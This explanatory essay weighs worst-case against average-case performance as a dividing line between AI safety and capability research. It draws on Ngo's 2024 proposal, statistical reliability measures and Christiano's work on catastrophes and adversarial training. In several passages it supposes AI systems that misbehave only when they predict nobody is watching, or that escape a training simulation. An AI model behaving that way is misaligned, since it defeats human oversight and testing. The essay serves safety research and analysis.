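# Worst-case versus average-case performance as a line between AI safety and AI capability research

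## What average-case and worst-case performance measure

AI researchers often divide their work into capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, and safety research, which keeps them from doing serious harm. One proposal would count work that raises performance on typical inputs (the average case) as capability research, and work that prevents rare but disastrous failures (the worst case) as safety research. Whether this test sorts research correctly depends a good deal on what "average" and "worst" mean, and people in the debate use both words loosely.

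The terms "average-case" and "worst-case" come from the analysis of algorithms, which studies how long programs take to run. Quicksort, a standard method for putting a list in order, needs about 25 million comparisons on average to sort a million shuffled items. If the list is already in order, the simplest version of quicksort needs about 500 billion. The average is enough to estimate the computing bill for sorting many shuffled lists, but someone who has promised to sort any list by a deadline has to plan for the worst case. For AI systems, the quantity of interest is usually error or harm, and there are more than two ways to summarize it.

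### Five summaries of loss

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, might pay a company's invoices. Here x is one task together with any chance events that affect the run, p(x) is how often that combination occurs, and L(x) is the loss, which measures how bad the agent's resulting action is. The loss is zero if the agent pays the right sum to the right supplier, small if a clerk has to correct a reference number, and very large if the agent wires the company's savings to a fraudster.

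Expected loss weights each outcome by its frequency and adds up the results:

E[L] = Σ p(x) · L(x)

Average-case performance measures expected loss. Accuracy, the figure that most tests of AI systems report, is a special case of this measure. If every failure has a loss of 1, expected loss equals the error rate, which is one minus accuracy.

Maximum loss is the worst case in the strict sense:

max L(x), over all possible x

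The worst-case formula doesn't include the frequency p(x), so an invoice that might turn up once in a thousand years counts as much as one that arrives every morning. This makes sense for a security engineer, whose opponent is looking for the rare one.

Quantile loss lies between the two. The u-quantile is the smallest figure that the loss stays at or below in a share u of cases:

q(u) = the smallest t for which P(L ≤ t) ≥ u

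Companies that run large websites describe their response times by percentile. A 99th percentile of two seconds means that 99 requests in 100 finish within two seconds. It gives no information about the remaining request, which might take three seconds or never finish.

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, fills that gap by averaging over the bad cases themselves. Rank all cases by cost, keep the most expensive fraction α, and take the mean:

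CVaR(α) = (1/α) · ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

When α is 1, the measure equals expected loss. As α shrinks towards zero, it approaches the largest loss that can occur under p. The average case and the worst case are therefore two ends of one scale, and anyone using the measure has to choose a value of α.

The probability of catastrophe, finally, is the chance that a single case costs at least some threshold c:

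P(L ≥ c)

A catastrophic failure is one whose harm is very large or impossible to undo, so someone has to choose the threshold c, and they can't derive it from statistics. The measure also counts a loss just over the threshold the same as a loss a thousand times greater.

Quantile loss at a high quantile, conditional value at risk with a small α, and the probability of catastrophe all describe tail performance, which is the frequency and severity of a system's rare but bad failures.

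### Nines

When failures are rare, percentages become awkward to read, and engineers count nines instead. The mathematician Terence Tao (2021), in *Nines of safety*, proposed using the unit for risks of every kind. An activity that avoids some bad outcome with probability p has

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

nines of safety against that outcome. A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, and each further nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Fractions are allowed: 95% comes to 1.3 nines.

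On this scale, two gains of one percentage point can differ greatly in size. *Nines of Reliability*, a section of the AI safety textbook by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, compares a rise from 62% to 63% with a rise from 98% to 99%. The first adds 0.012 of a nine and the second adds 0.301, about 25 times as much, because the first removes one failure in 38 and the second removes half of all failures.

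Nines also make the risk from repeated exposure easy to calculate. At k nines, the first failure comes after 10^k trials on average. Repeating a risky activity n times removes roughly log₁₀(n) nines, so a year of daily exposure removes about 2.6. An agent with five nines against disaster on any one day has about 2.4 nines over a year, or roughly a 0.4% chance of disaster.

That rule assumes that the trials are independent, and Tao warns that it is only a crude guide where they are not. In his example, some workers have learned to do a job flawlessly and the rest fail at it every time. If one worker in a hundred is untrained, a worker picked at random has a 99% chance (two nines) of completing a single job without failure, and the same chance of completing a thousand, because the only risk is picking an untrained worker. If failures were independent and occurred at the same rate, at least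 one failure in the thousand jobs would be almost certain.

A count of nines refers to a particular bad outcome but doesn't measure how bad that outcome is. In reply to a reader, Tao pointed out that people happily use weather forecasts that are wrong a quarter of the time (0.6 of a nine) but would refuse to board an aircraft expected to crash on one flight in a thousand (three nines).

### Repeated attempts at the same task

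Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent built on one can succeed at a task and later fail at the same task. A single success rate, which researchers call pass@1, does not show whether this happens.

Researchers who study automatic programming introduced an early measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming because automatic tests can identify a working program among broken ones. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents on serving simulated customers of a shop and an airline, added a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the chance that all k attempts succeed. This matters in customer service because an agent that ruins a customer's booking has harmed that customer, even if another attempt might have gone well.

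For independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the formulas are short. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives the one for pass^k:

pass^k = p^k, and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts, the chance that all eight of eight attempts succeed (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The chance that at least one succeeds (pass@8) is 1 − 0.1⁸, or 99.999999%. Pass@8 is the relevant measure when somebody can check the eight attempts and keep a good one, while pass^8 is relevant when they have to use all eight.

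Nobody observes p directly, and estimating pass^k from a handful of runs takes some care. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, Yao and colleagues compute the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. They then average over tasks. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 8, the answer is 20%, because a random choice of eight runs leaves out the one failure only two times in ten. Raising the observed 90% to the eighth power would give 43%. That shortcut comes out too high on average, since a lucky sample lifts the eighth power by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. The counting method is right on average over many tasks, though for any single task it is very noisy.

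A benchmark's pass^k should be calculated by raising each task's success rate to the kth power and then averaging the results. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of agents on 507 business tasks with 20 runs of each, defines it this way. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give an example that shows why the order matters. An agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task, which makes up three quarters of its work, and 80% of the time on another, which makes up the rest. Its mean success rate is 35%. Raising that mean to the eighth power gives a pass^8 of about 0.02%. Calculating it task by task gives about 4.2%, nearly 200 times higher, and almost all of that comes from the easier task.

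Real results show the same pattern. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, in 2024, it completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt. If its success rate had been the same on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%, but they measured about 25%. The model must have been fairly dependable on some tasks and poor on others, which the 61% average does not show. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) interprets a wide gap between pass@k and pass^k as a sign that success depends heavily on chance exploration. It also criticizes many studies for reporting only pass@1, too often from a single run.

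Pass^k is stricter than pass@1, but it still counts successes and does not distinguish an agent that fails harmlessly from one that fails disastrously. Milletarì and Kundu say that such statistics do not replace evaluating how severe the failures are.

### Two agents compared

Suppose that the company has to choose between two invoice-paying agents. Agent A handles 99% of its tasks correctly, but one task in 10,000 ends in disaster. Agent B handles only 95% correctly, and one task in 100 million ends in disaster. An ordinary error costs 1 unit and a disaster costs 1,000,000. (The disasters are among the errors, which hardly affects the sums.)

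Agent A's expected loss per task is about 0.01 from ordinary errors plus 1,000,000 / 10,000 = 100 from disasters. Agent B's is about 0.05 from ordinary errors plus 1,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 0.01 from disasters, or 0.06 in all.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 95% | A |
| 99% quantile of loss | 0 | 1 | A |
| Expected loss | about 100 | about 0.06 | B |
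| Mean loss in the worst 1% of tasks | about 10,000 | about 2 | B |
| Nines against disaster, per task | 4 | 8 | B |
| Maximum loss | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | neither |

Agent A makes a fifth as many errors as agent B but costs more than 1,600 times as much to run. The 99% quantile wrongly favors A because all of A's disasters lie beyond it, and only a quantile above 99.99% reflects them. Maximum loss doesn't help the company choose either. Each agent causes a disaster on some task, so they tie on this measure, even though A causes disasters 10,000 times as often.

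Because agents A and B tie in the worst case, a strict worst-case criterion would give no credit for turning A into B. Few people who want safety research to address the worst case can mean that. Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024), one of the main statements of the proposal, describes its target as "worst-case misbehavior, which may arise very rarely". How rarely a failure occurs affects tail performance but not maximum loss. In most of this debate, then, "worst case" is best read as tail performance. The strict meaning applies in arguments about an opponent who searches for the worst input, or about guarantees that must hold for every input.

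The table is also a problem for the other half of the contrast. Expected loss is an average, and agent B's is far lower. A company that wanted only the lowest average cost would buy agent B, the safer agent, without considering worst cases. Accuracy is misleading in this example because it averages the wrong costs, counting a misplaced reference number and the loss of the company's savings as 1 each. An average over true costs already includes rare disasters, and it limits how likely they can be. Since losses are never negative here, the chance of a loss of c or more cannot exceed the expected loss divided by c (Markov's inequality), so an expected loss of 0.06 guarantees that disasters costing 1,000,000 happen on at most six tasks in 100 million.

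Benchmark averages rarely reflect how much harm each failure does. In *τ-bench*, an agent scores 1 if the database ends in the right state and its messages to the customer contain the required information, and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full score may not mean a good outcome. For example, an agent that issues a refund without first asking the customer to confirm has broken the shop's rules but can still score 1. *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts a technical fault, such as a failed connection, as a failed attempt, just as it does a wrong change to the company's records. These choices are reasonable for measuring competence, but they mean that the "average performance" people contrast with safety nearly always leaves out the size of the harm.

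Accounting for the size of a disaster requires judging how bad it is compared with an ordinary error, and the ranking of the two agents depends on that judgement. If a disaster were less than about 400 times as bad as an ordinary error, agent A would have the lower expected loss and the company should buy A. For some harms, there may be no sensible way to make this comparison. If a disaster is infinitely bad, both agents have an infinite expected loss, so the average can't rank them, but the probability of disaster still can. Someone could also accept a loss of 1,000,000 for a disaster and still want to give bad outcomes more weight than the average does. That preference is coherent, and conditional value at risk expresses it, but it is a stronger demand than an average that counts disasters in full. People who argue about the worst case don't always make clear which of the two they want.

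Frequencies need the same scrutiny as costs. A comment on Ngo's post objects that it is unclear what distribution the average runs over, and that rare failures can have systematic causes instead of being bad luck. At a billion invoices a day, agent B's rate of one disaster per 100 million tasks means ten disasters a day, though the rate sounds negligible for a single company. The rate also depends on which invoices arrive. If a fraudster finds out which odd invoice sets off B's disaster and submits it as one invoice in every thousand, B's expected loss rises from 0.06 to about 1,000 per task, even though the agent is unchanged and its accuracy barely moves. That is ten times agent A's expected loss on the ordinary stream.

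## The proposal that safety research is research on the worst case

Richard Ngo published *Defining alignment research* on 19 August 2024 on web forums where people who work on AI risk discuss ideas. He had been on a safety team at the AI company DeepMind before moving to OpenAI, where, according to the podcast Manifold, he was on a team that forecast the capabilities and risks of advanced AI.

Ngo wrote about "alignment" rather than "safety". One participant in *Alignment and capabilities*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines an aligned AI as one that tries to do what its designer intended it to try to do. Ngo thinks "aligned" and "capable" are useful words for describing AI systems but much less useful for describing research. For example, a system that writes excellent software but hides security holes in it is capable and misaligned. A training method has no aims of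 its own, so people who call work on one "alignment research" are usually making a claim about the method's effects.

### Why Ngo does not sort research by its effects

Ngo gives three reasons why it doesn't work to classify a project as alignment or capability research by whether its results help make AI systems more aligned or more capable.

The effects of research are hard to predict, and the best research tends to have effects in many areas. Early physicists studied the motions of the stars and found laws that also apply on Earth. Ngo expects breakthroughs in understanding neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, to be just as widely useful. He also lists alignment work that has made AI systems more capable, or plausibly will. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. This makes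 language models more obedient and better at completing tasks. Scalable oversight, which helps people judge AI work that they couldn't check unaided, can catch misbehavior and also improve training data. In one study that Ngo cites, language models acting as critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI agents, was secretive about its research partly because it thought the results might speed up AI progress.

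RLHF shows how hard it is to sort research into safety and capabilities, even in hindsight. Two researchers who worked at OpenAI, Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano, disagree about how much it advanced AI. In *What just happened?*, a later essay on how alignment researchers helped to advance AI, Ngo points to InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with RLHF to follow instructions. People preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. OpenAI later used the same techniques in ChatGPT, and Ngo counts ChatGPT's launch among the events that have accelerated AI most, because it drew many billions of dollars into the field. Christiano, who worked on RLHF as an alignment project, thinks it mattered less. He expects that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good dialogue.

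Ngo's second reason is that alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the more of the existing research they consider useless or harmful. The writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky takes roughly this pessimistic view, while Christiano has defended work on RLHF and on agents built from language models.

The third reason is that the two labels leave out most of the field. Much research improves AI on a narrow task, such as spotting defects on a production line, and is unlikely to help much with anything else. Ngo calls this applications research and counts it as neither alignment nor capability research. He says that comparisons of how many people work on alignment and on capabilities are misleading if they ignore it.

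### Worst cases and inner workings

Ngo can't classify research one project at a time, so he relies instead on general principles about which kinds of research help prevent misaligned AI. He defends two such principles.

One proposed difference between safety and capability research is that safety research focuses on the worst case. Most machine-learning researchers try to raise average performance, whereas alignment researchers mainly want to prevent misbehavior that may be very rare and happens mostly when a model expects nobody to detect it.

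The other is a scientific approach, by which Ngo means trying to understand how AI systems work instead of only trying to make them work. He finds this too broad, because scientific research on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network during training, will mostly produce better optimizers. So he narrows the criterion to research on cognition (what goes on inside a model) rather than behavior (what it does).

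Ngo takes the contrast from the history of psychology. In the mid-twentieth century, behaviorists such as B. F. Skinner held that science could describe only what people and animals do, not their mental states. Skinner treated language as a set of learned responses. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that this couldn't explain how people understand new sentences, and psychologists eventually studied behavior and cognition together. Ngo thinks that machine learning today resembles psychology in the 1950s. Its researchers study how training data shapes behavior, and they assume that rules of thumb produce the behavior unless someone shows otherwise.

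The two criteria support each other, though Ngo presents them separately. If a model misbehaves only when it predicts that no one is observing it, its observed behavior may not reveal the problem. A researcher who could read the model's goals from its inner workings might find the problem before the model misbehaved.

### A spectrum with nine examples

Ngo combines the criteria in a table. Its columns run from average-case to worst-case research, with a "pessimistic" case in between, and its rows run from engineering to the science of cognition.

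| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Science of behavior | Optimization science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Science of cognition | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand inputs designed to make a model fail. Researchers in AI control look for ways to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to do harm. Researchers in concept-based interpretability look inside a network for concepts people would recognize, while those in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the network's computations step by step. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of what it means for anything, human or machine, to have beliefs and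 goals.

Ngo defines capability research as work near the top left corner, where scaling is, and alignment research as work near the bottom right, where agent foundations is, with everything else on a spectrum between them. He admits that the placements are subjective. For example, researchers have studied adversarial attacks quite rigorously, but he puts adversarial robustness in the engineering row because the best defenses so far are makeshift.

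That placement matters because the claim that safety research is research on the worst case keeps only one of Ngo's two criteria. Judged by its column alone, adversarial robustness is as much alignment research as agent foundations is, but by Ngo's full definition it is much less so. Although Ngo gives no way of measuring distance on the spectrum, if each step right or down counts as one, agent foundations is four steps from scaling, AI control and mechanistic interpretability are three, and adversarial robustness is two. Concept-based interpretability is also two steps away, even though it is in the average-case column.

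Ngo isn't entirely consistent about this. In his last sentence he says that, for him, promoting alignment means advancing "worst-case and/or cognitivist AI research". The "or" means that either criterion is enough, so adversarial robustness and concept-based interpretability both qualify.

### From alignment to safety

Replacing "alignment" with "safety" makes the claim broader and in some places weaker. Ngo is concerned with systems that pursue the wrong goals. AI safety in the everyday sense also covers a diagnostic program that misreads a scan and a criminal who uses an obedient chatbot to plan a fraud.

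The misread scan is a failure of skill. Improving a program's typical skill should prevent at least some of its rare errors, so the line between average-case and worst-case work is less convincing for mistakes than for hidden bad goals. The criminal does fit the worst-case idea well, because he will keep rephrasing his request until he finds a version that works.

Some safety work deals with harms that are neither rare nor extreme. In *What just happened?*, Ngo describes how AI companies built up a field that tries to stop chatbots from giving biased or offensive answers, which he calls "product safety" or, less charitably, "brand safety". A biased answer to a common question is a typical-case failure, so a worst-case definition would exclude research on it from safety. Some people would welcome that result, while others would take it as evidence that the definition is too narrow.

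### The four premises

Ngo's case for the worst-case criterion takes up only three paragraphs, and he doesn't set it out formally. It comes down to four premises:

1. The most dangerous misbehavior is rare.
2. Work on average performance does not remove it.
3. Removing it takes different skills from raising the average.
4. Competition pushes developers towards the average.

If all four are true, nobody will do enough work on rare misbehavior by accident. Some people have to make it their main job.

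**Rarity.** Ngo is right to hedge this premise, because a failure that is rare overall can still be likely in the circumstances that produce it. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a task contains clear signs that nobody is watching, and one task in 100,000 contains them. Its failure rate is 0.001%. If a company then gives it unsupervised work, so that one task in ten contains those signs, the rate rises to 10% although the model hasn't changed. The premise therefore depends on how people use a system as well as on the system itself, so it could stop being true.

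Rare failures are difficult to work on because researchers have few examples to study. They can look for more by attacking the model themselves (red-teaming), but Ngo points out that they will find only the failures they are clever enough to provoke. A mathematical proof that a model is safe would avoid this problem, but nobody yet knows how to state most of the relevant properties precisely, let alone prove them, and Ngo thinks that doing so would take significant breakthroughs.

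**Separation from the average.** The second premise has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that people who work on average performance get no credit for removing rare failures, which is nearly always true. For example, if an agent completes 90% of the tasks on a 500-task benchmark, its score varies by about 1.3 percentage points by chance. Eliminating a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would raise its true success rate by at most 0.01 points, less than a hundredth of that variation, so a team that relies on the benchmark could not detect the improvement.

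The strong form is that work on average performance leaves rare failures in place whether or not anyone is measuring them. That doesn't follow from the weak form, because training that improves a model in general could remove rare failures as a side effect. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, by several measures that include compliance with their developers' written specifications. But it also reports that the improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes that come with greater capability, and that adversarial robustness remains unsolved.

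Ngo doesn't claim the strong form. He expects work on the two kinds of behavior to overlap sometimes but generally to "look fairly different", and he allows that highly principled capability research could in theory help with alignment. The weak form may be enough for his purposes, as long as the side effects of ordinary progress are too small or too uncertain to rely on.

On skills, Ngo compares safety research with computer security, a comparison he credits to Yudkowsky's writing on the "security mindset", the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail. An ordinary programmer checks that a login page accepts the right password, while a security specialist types a database command into the username box to see whether the page will run it. Ngo says that in an ideal world most software engineering would count as security work, because engineers would build security in from the start.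 In practice, secure systems need a different skill set and rarely get built unless security is some team's main priority.

The comparison with computer security supports having specialists more strongly than it supports a difference in kind between two sorts of research, because Ngo's ideal world has no such difference. Security is a separate job because of how companies train and reward programmers, and in a company that rewarded them differently, the same work would be careful engineering. The comparison also makes the AI problem look easier to solve than it is. When a specialist finds a security hole, a programmer can usually find the faulty line of code and correct it. A neural network has no such line, and a developer who trains away one bad response may not know whether similar ones remain.

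Ngo says that in practice there is "a lot of pressure" to sacrifice worst-case performance for average-case performance. The discussion *Alignment and capabilities* opens with the opposite suspicion, that alignment may get plenty of attention because AI companies find aligned systems more useful. A participant replied that if "capabilities" covers anything that makes an AI more useful or desirable to somebody, alignment research is by definition part of capability research, but only a very small part. Faster and cheaper chips, for example, improve capabilities but do nothing for alignment.

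Both can be right, depending on who suffers when a system fails. A company whose invoice-paying agent might wire away its savings has a strong reason to pay for a safer one, provided it can tell which one is safer. It has less reason to pay if the likely victims are strangers, or if the failure is so rare that no buyer would see it during a trial. Customers reward alignment they notice, and they mostly notice typical behavior. RLHF fits this pattern. Christiano and others took it up as a first step towards better oversight, and companies adopted it because it made chatbots people wanted to use. *What just happened?* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying that a real chatbot needed it.

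Together, the premises are a good argument for giving worst-case work its own people and money, but they don't establish that alignment research consists of work on the worst case. Premises three and four describe how companies and researchers behave now. A law that made developers pay for every rare disaster would immediately weaken premise four without changing the research. A difficulty also remains from Ngo's second reason for not sorting research by effects. He chooses his criteria because he thinks research that meets them helps prevent misalignment, so people who disagree about how misalignment would come about can also disagree about the criteria.

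### Defining research by the researcher's goal

One reader replied to Ngo with a simpler definition, in which alignment research primarily aims to make AIs aligned and capability research primarily aims to make them more capable. This reader wanted people who spend their days designing the training run that will produce human-level AI to ask instead whether their colleagues' AI would be aligned, and how to improve the odds. The reader thought that moving people from scalable oversight to agent foundations, a step towards the alignment corner of Ngo's table, was unimportant and possibly harmful. Ngo accepted that last point and said he would add a note that a research direction's place on the spectrum should also depend on how feasible it is.

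He rejected the definition with two counterexamples. Someone who only wants to know how neural networks work isn't aiming at alignment, so the definition would exclude their research even if it turned out to be very useful for alignment. Someone who trains a more powerful model than any before in order to study its alignment does have that aim, so the definition would count building the most advanced AI as alignment research.

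Ngo's example of the first case was Chris Olah, a pioneer in studying the inner workings of neural networks. A person could read all of Olah's papers and still not know whether he was an alignment researcher in this sense, because the answer depends on how much of his motivation is curiosity. Ngo also worried that funders using this definition to award alignment grants would favor applicants who profess the right beliefs.

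The reader was content to use the term "basic science" for work done from pure curiosity, and thought motives were easier to judge than long-term effects because people usually state their motives. The reader also agreed that funders should consider whether a proposal is useful. The definition was meant to advise researchers on what to work on.

The goal-based definition serves that purpose well because researchers know more about their own aims than about what their work will lead to. It works badly for outsiders trying to classify research, as the history of OpenAI shows. In *What just happened?*, Ngo recalls that a colleague there presented WebGPT, a project to let language models browse the internet, as alignment work, arguing that models that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers motivated by alignment joined the project, and WebGPT became the direct predecessor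 of ChatGPT. Their goals may have been sincere, but a funder who judged the project by those goals would still have paid for a large advance in capability. A funder who asked whether it addressed rare, harmful misbehavior would at least have had grounds for doubt.

### Robust and fragile methods

The second reader, who raised the earlier objection about unclear distributions and systematic failures, broadly agreed with Ngo and proposed replacing "worst-case versus average-case" with "robust versus fragile". In this reader's sense, a fragile method works as long as people can tolerate failures, because they can correct the system after each one until they are satisfied. They need a robust method when they can't tolerate even one failure.

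This moves the dividing line from how often a system fails to what people can do about the failure afterwards. A spam filter that loses one email in a thousand needs only a fragile method, since users complain and the developers adjust it. A program that controls a dam's floodgates needs a robust method even if it fails less often. Christiano draws a related line between high-stakes and low-stakes decisions. The new wording also covers a model that misbehaves whenever it predicts with near certainty that nobody is watching. Its failures look random in the overall figures but follow a rule, and the important question is whether anyone can learn that rule before the damage is done.

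The same reader responded to the objection that worst-case research also improves capability. The reader conceded that robust methods help with capability, but argued that fragile methods are often enough to advance it and are unlikely to be enough to solve alignment. On this view, alignment is distinct because it requires robust methods, even though other work also benefits from them. The argument assumes that capability can advance far on fragile methods, which people who regard reliability as part of capability deny.

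The change of wording creates two problems. "Can't afford even one failure" is an absolute standard, but no method guarantees zero failures, so somebody still has to decide what probability of failure is acceptable and which distribution to use. The label also describes a situation more naturally than a piece of research. Finding failures and patching them one at a time is a fragile method when the failures happen to real customers, but a company can use the same method in a sealed test environment, where any number of failures is acceptable.

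### Ngo's later position

Ngo has since become more pessimistic about the label "alignment research". In a note he later added under the post, he still called the post underrated, because people who don't know what they mean by alignment research get confused about what the field is trying to do. Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, then listed "alignment research" among several concepts too vague or confused to support clear thinking about advanced AI. His position changed less than this may suggest, because the list links to the 2024 post, which opens with the same complaint, and he didn't discuss the worst-case criterion there.

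In *What just happened?*, Ngo goes further and writes that the distinction between alignment and capability research has lost most of its meaning. He spent some time trying to salvage it, and has given up on "alignment research" as a rallying cry. He considers "AI safety" an even worse term, useful mainly as the name of a social group. He complains that people at the leading companies stretched the word "alignment" to cover work they wanted to do anyway, and a stricter definition would not stop people who ignore it.

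He now prefers to promote what he calls high-integrity scientific research, and he advises people to choose directions that reward deep investigation. Both are closer to his second criterion than to the worst case. He has also become more suspicious of scalable oversight, which is at the center of his table. He expects most work on it to be good enough to produce important training data for current models, but not good enough to reliably oversee much more capable ones. In 2024 he had warned that forecasts like this one, about what research will lead to, are very hard to make.

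## Why rare catastrophes may need different methods

The best argument for Ngo's worst-case criterion doesn't depend on the label "alignment research", which he has given up on. Developers usually improve an AI system by letting it make mistakes and training it on the results, which works only if the mistakes are tolerable. Paul Christiano has worked out when they are, and his answer explains why preventing rare catastrophes may take different methods from raising average performance.

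### When there is time to correct errors

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. In that case, only average behavior matters, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Recommending films is low-stakes in this sense, but running AI systems that could quickly seize resources or corrupt their own training is not, even if nearly all of their decisions are harmless.

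In his formal version, a system receives T inputs in turn and chooses an output y for each. U[t](y) is the expected value of choosing y at step t and then behaving as an aligned system would at every later step. The largest difference that a single choice can make to U is ρ. The delay before a lesson takes effect is k, so developers can train the system on everything up to step t before it makes decision t + k. The low-stakes goal is for the system's total value to fall short of an aligned system's by no more than about

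ρ · k · √T

This shortfall grows with the square root of T, so the average loss per decision shrinks as T grows. Suppose a wrong decision costs at most $1 and retraining lags 100 decisions behind. Ignoring a constant factor, the formula limits the total loss to $100,000 over a million decisions (10 cents each) and $1 million over 100 million decisions (1 cent each). For an invoice agent that can lose $1 million in one transfer, the limit over the first million invoices is $100 billion, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

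The formula works because U measures only the damage from a single decision, on the assumption that behavior afterwards is good. The total shortfall is therefore the sum of the shortfalls on single decisions, which training can reduce. In the theory of online learning, where a program updates itself as new cases arrive, such a sum grows no faster than √T if the loss function is convex (shaped like a bowl, with no dips other than the lowest one). Neural networks don't have convex loss functions, so Christiano can't prove the result for them, though he expects something similar to hold. He also acknowledges that nobody can compute U exactly.

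If the argument holds, developers in a low-stakes setting don't have to anticipate difficult cases. When the inputs change, the system may do badly until it is retrained, but the delay does little harm because each mistake is small. If one decision can do irreversible damage, retraining would come too late, and the catastrophe might also destroy the developers' ability to retrain anything. They therefore have to get the system right in advance, including on inputs it wasn't trained on.

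Low-stakes settings can be dangerous too, however. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI could still do enormous harm there if people couldn't understand the steps, because the situation would deteriorate a little at a time. He treats this as half of the alignment problem. On the AXRP podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, divides the problem the same way, into telling good actions from bad ones well enough to train on, and avoiding catastrophes. Only the second is about the worst case, so defining safety research as worst-case research would leave out half of what Christiano is trying to solve.

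### What a clean test record proves

Testing runs into a similar limit. If a system fails on a fraction p of independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

A thousand clean trials therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials, and one in 100 million takes about 300 million. A single failure among the three million raises the bound to about 1.6 in a million, and the tester then needs about 4.7 million trials in total to bring it back down to one in a million. These figures are for 95% confidence, and higher confidence requires more trials. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which tests language models on school mathematics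 problems, uses a stricter confidence level, so its upper bound for models that made no errors in a million evaluations is 5.3 in a million rather than three.

The trials also have to be independent. If a tester writes 1,000 invoices and rewords each one 3,000 times, the agent has faced three million invoices but perhaps only 1,000 distinct problems.

Even then, the bound applies only to the mix of inputs in the test. If no input is more than r times as common in real use as in the test, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of r. For ordinary changes in business, r might be 10 or 100, but it has no useful limit when a fraudster keeps submitting one odd invoice. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that reliability depends on how a particular person uses a model, so one figure can't serve everyone. Its comparison with how engineers assess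 safety equipment lists both statistical bounds for rare events and evidence that doesn't come from tests.

### Searching for failures

If waiting for failures is too dangerous and random testing is too slow, developers can search for failures deliberately. Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) describes how this could work and defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people aren't willing to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian.

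In Christiano's model, an agent goes through a series of episodes and earns a reward in each. During training, developers can also show any sequence of observations and actions to an "oracle", perhaps a human reviewer, who judges whether it is catastrophic. The sequence can be invented, so training can start before the agent has done anything in the real world. Once the agent acts in the real world, there is no time to ask the oracle, and one catastrophe means failure. Christiano scores a learning method on the probability of catastrophe and on the total reward if there is none. He doesn't add the two scores together, so a high reward can't make up for a catastrophe.

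With unlimited questions to the oracle, researchers could run the agent in every possible environment, give it a reward of −1 for any catastrophe, retrain it, and repeat until no catastrophes remained. But there are too many environments to test. If an episode has 50 steps and the world can respond in ten ways at each step, there are 10^50 of them.

Christiano's practical substitute is adversarial training, in which a second program plays the part of the environment and earns a reward for provoking a catastrophe. The agent starts a real episode only after surviving some number of these games in a row. Developers then have to hope that if the adversary can't provoke a catastrophe, nothing in the real world will either. Christiano doubted that this would be enough on its own. *Online Learning 2*, a follow-up that develops a version of the idea, describes two ways its procedure could fail: the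 system might escape the training simulation, where failures are supposed to be harmless, or developers might not know which inputs to expect.

The model also assumes that some way of behaving avoids catastrophe in every environment. A commenter called this a strong assumption. If the oracle judges only outcomes, an environment can always produce a disaster that the agent did nothing to cause. The oracle therefore has to judge the agent's decisions, which is harder, especially if the agent is more capable than the oracle.

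In 2018 Christiano reviewed three groups of techniques for improving worst-case performance. He thought the difficulty of this problem was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with current methods might be impossible.

Adversarial training was one of the three, and he illustrated its weakness with a hypothetical in which finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. The 25th failure would take about a year to find and the 35th about 1,000 years, but a system used worldwide might run into both within days.

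Verification aims to prove mathematically that no input makes the system misbehave. Listing every input with its result would prove this, but the list would be impossibly long, so researchers look for shorter proofs. One commenter thought verification wouldn't work unless researchers combined it with something else, because misbehavior is so hard to specify.

Interpretability (Christiano called it transparency) offers a shortcut for finding failures in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal. Training can only make a system competent at things it does during training, so whatever produces such behavior should already be active then, and researchers could look for it in the model's ordinary workings. A system that fails because something new confuses it gives them no such clue. Christiano also warned against repeatedly training away whatever the tools reveal, since this might remove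 only the failures people can understand. He thought a developer with unreliable tools who found one potential catastrophe should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

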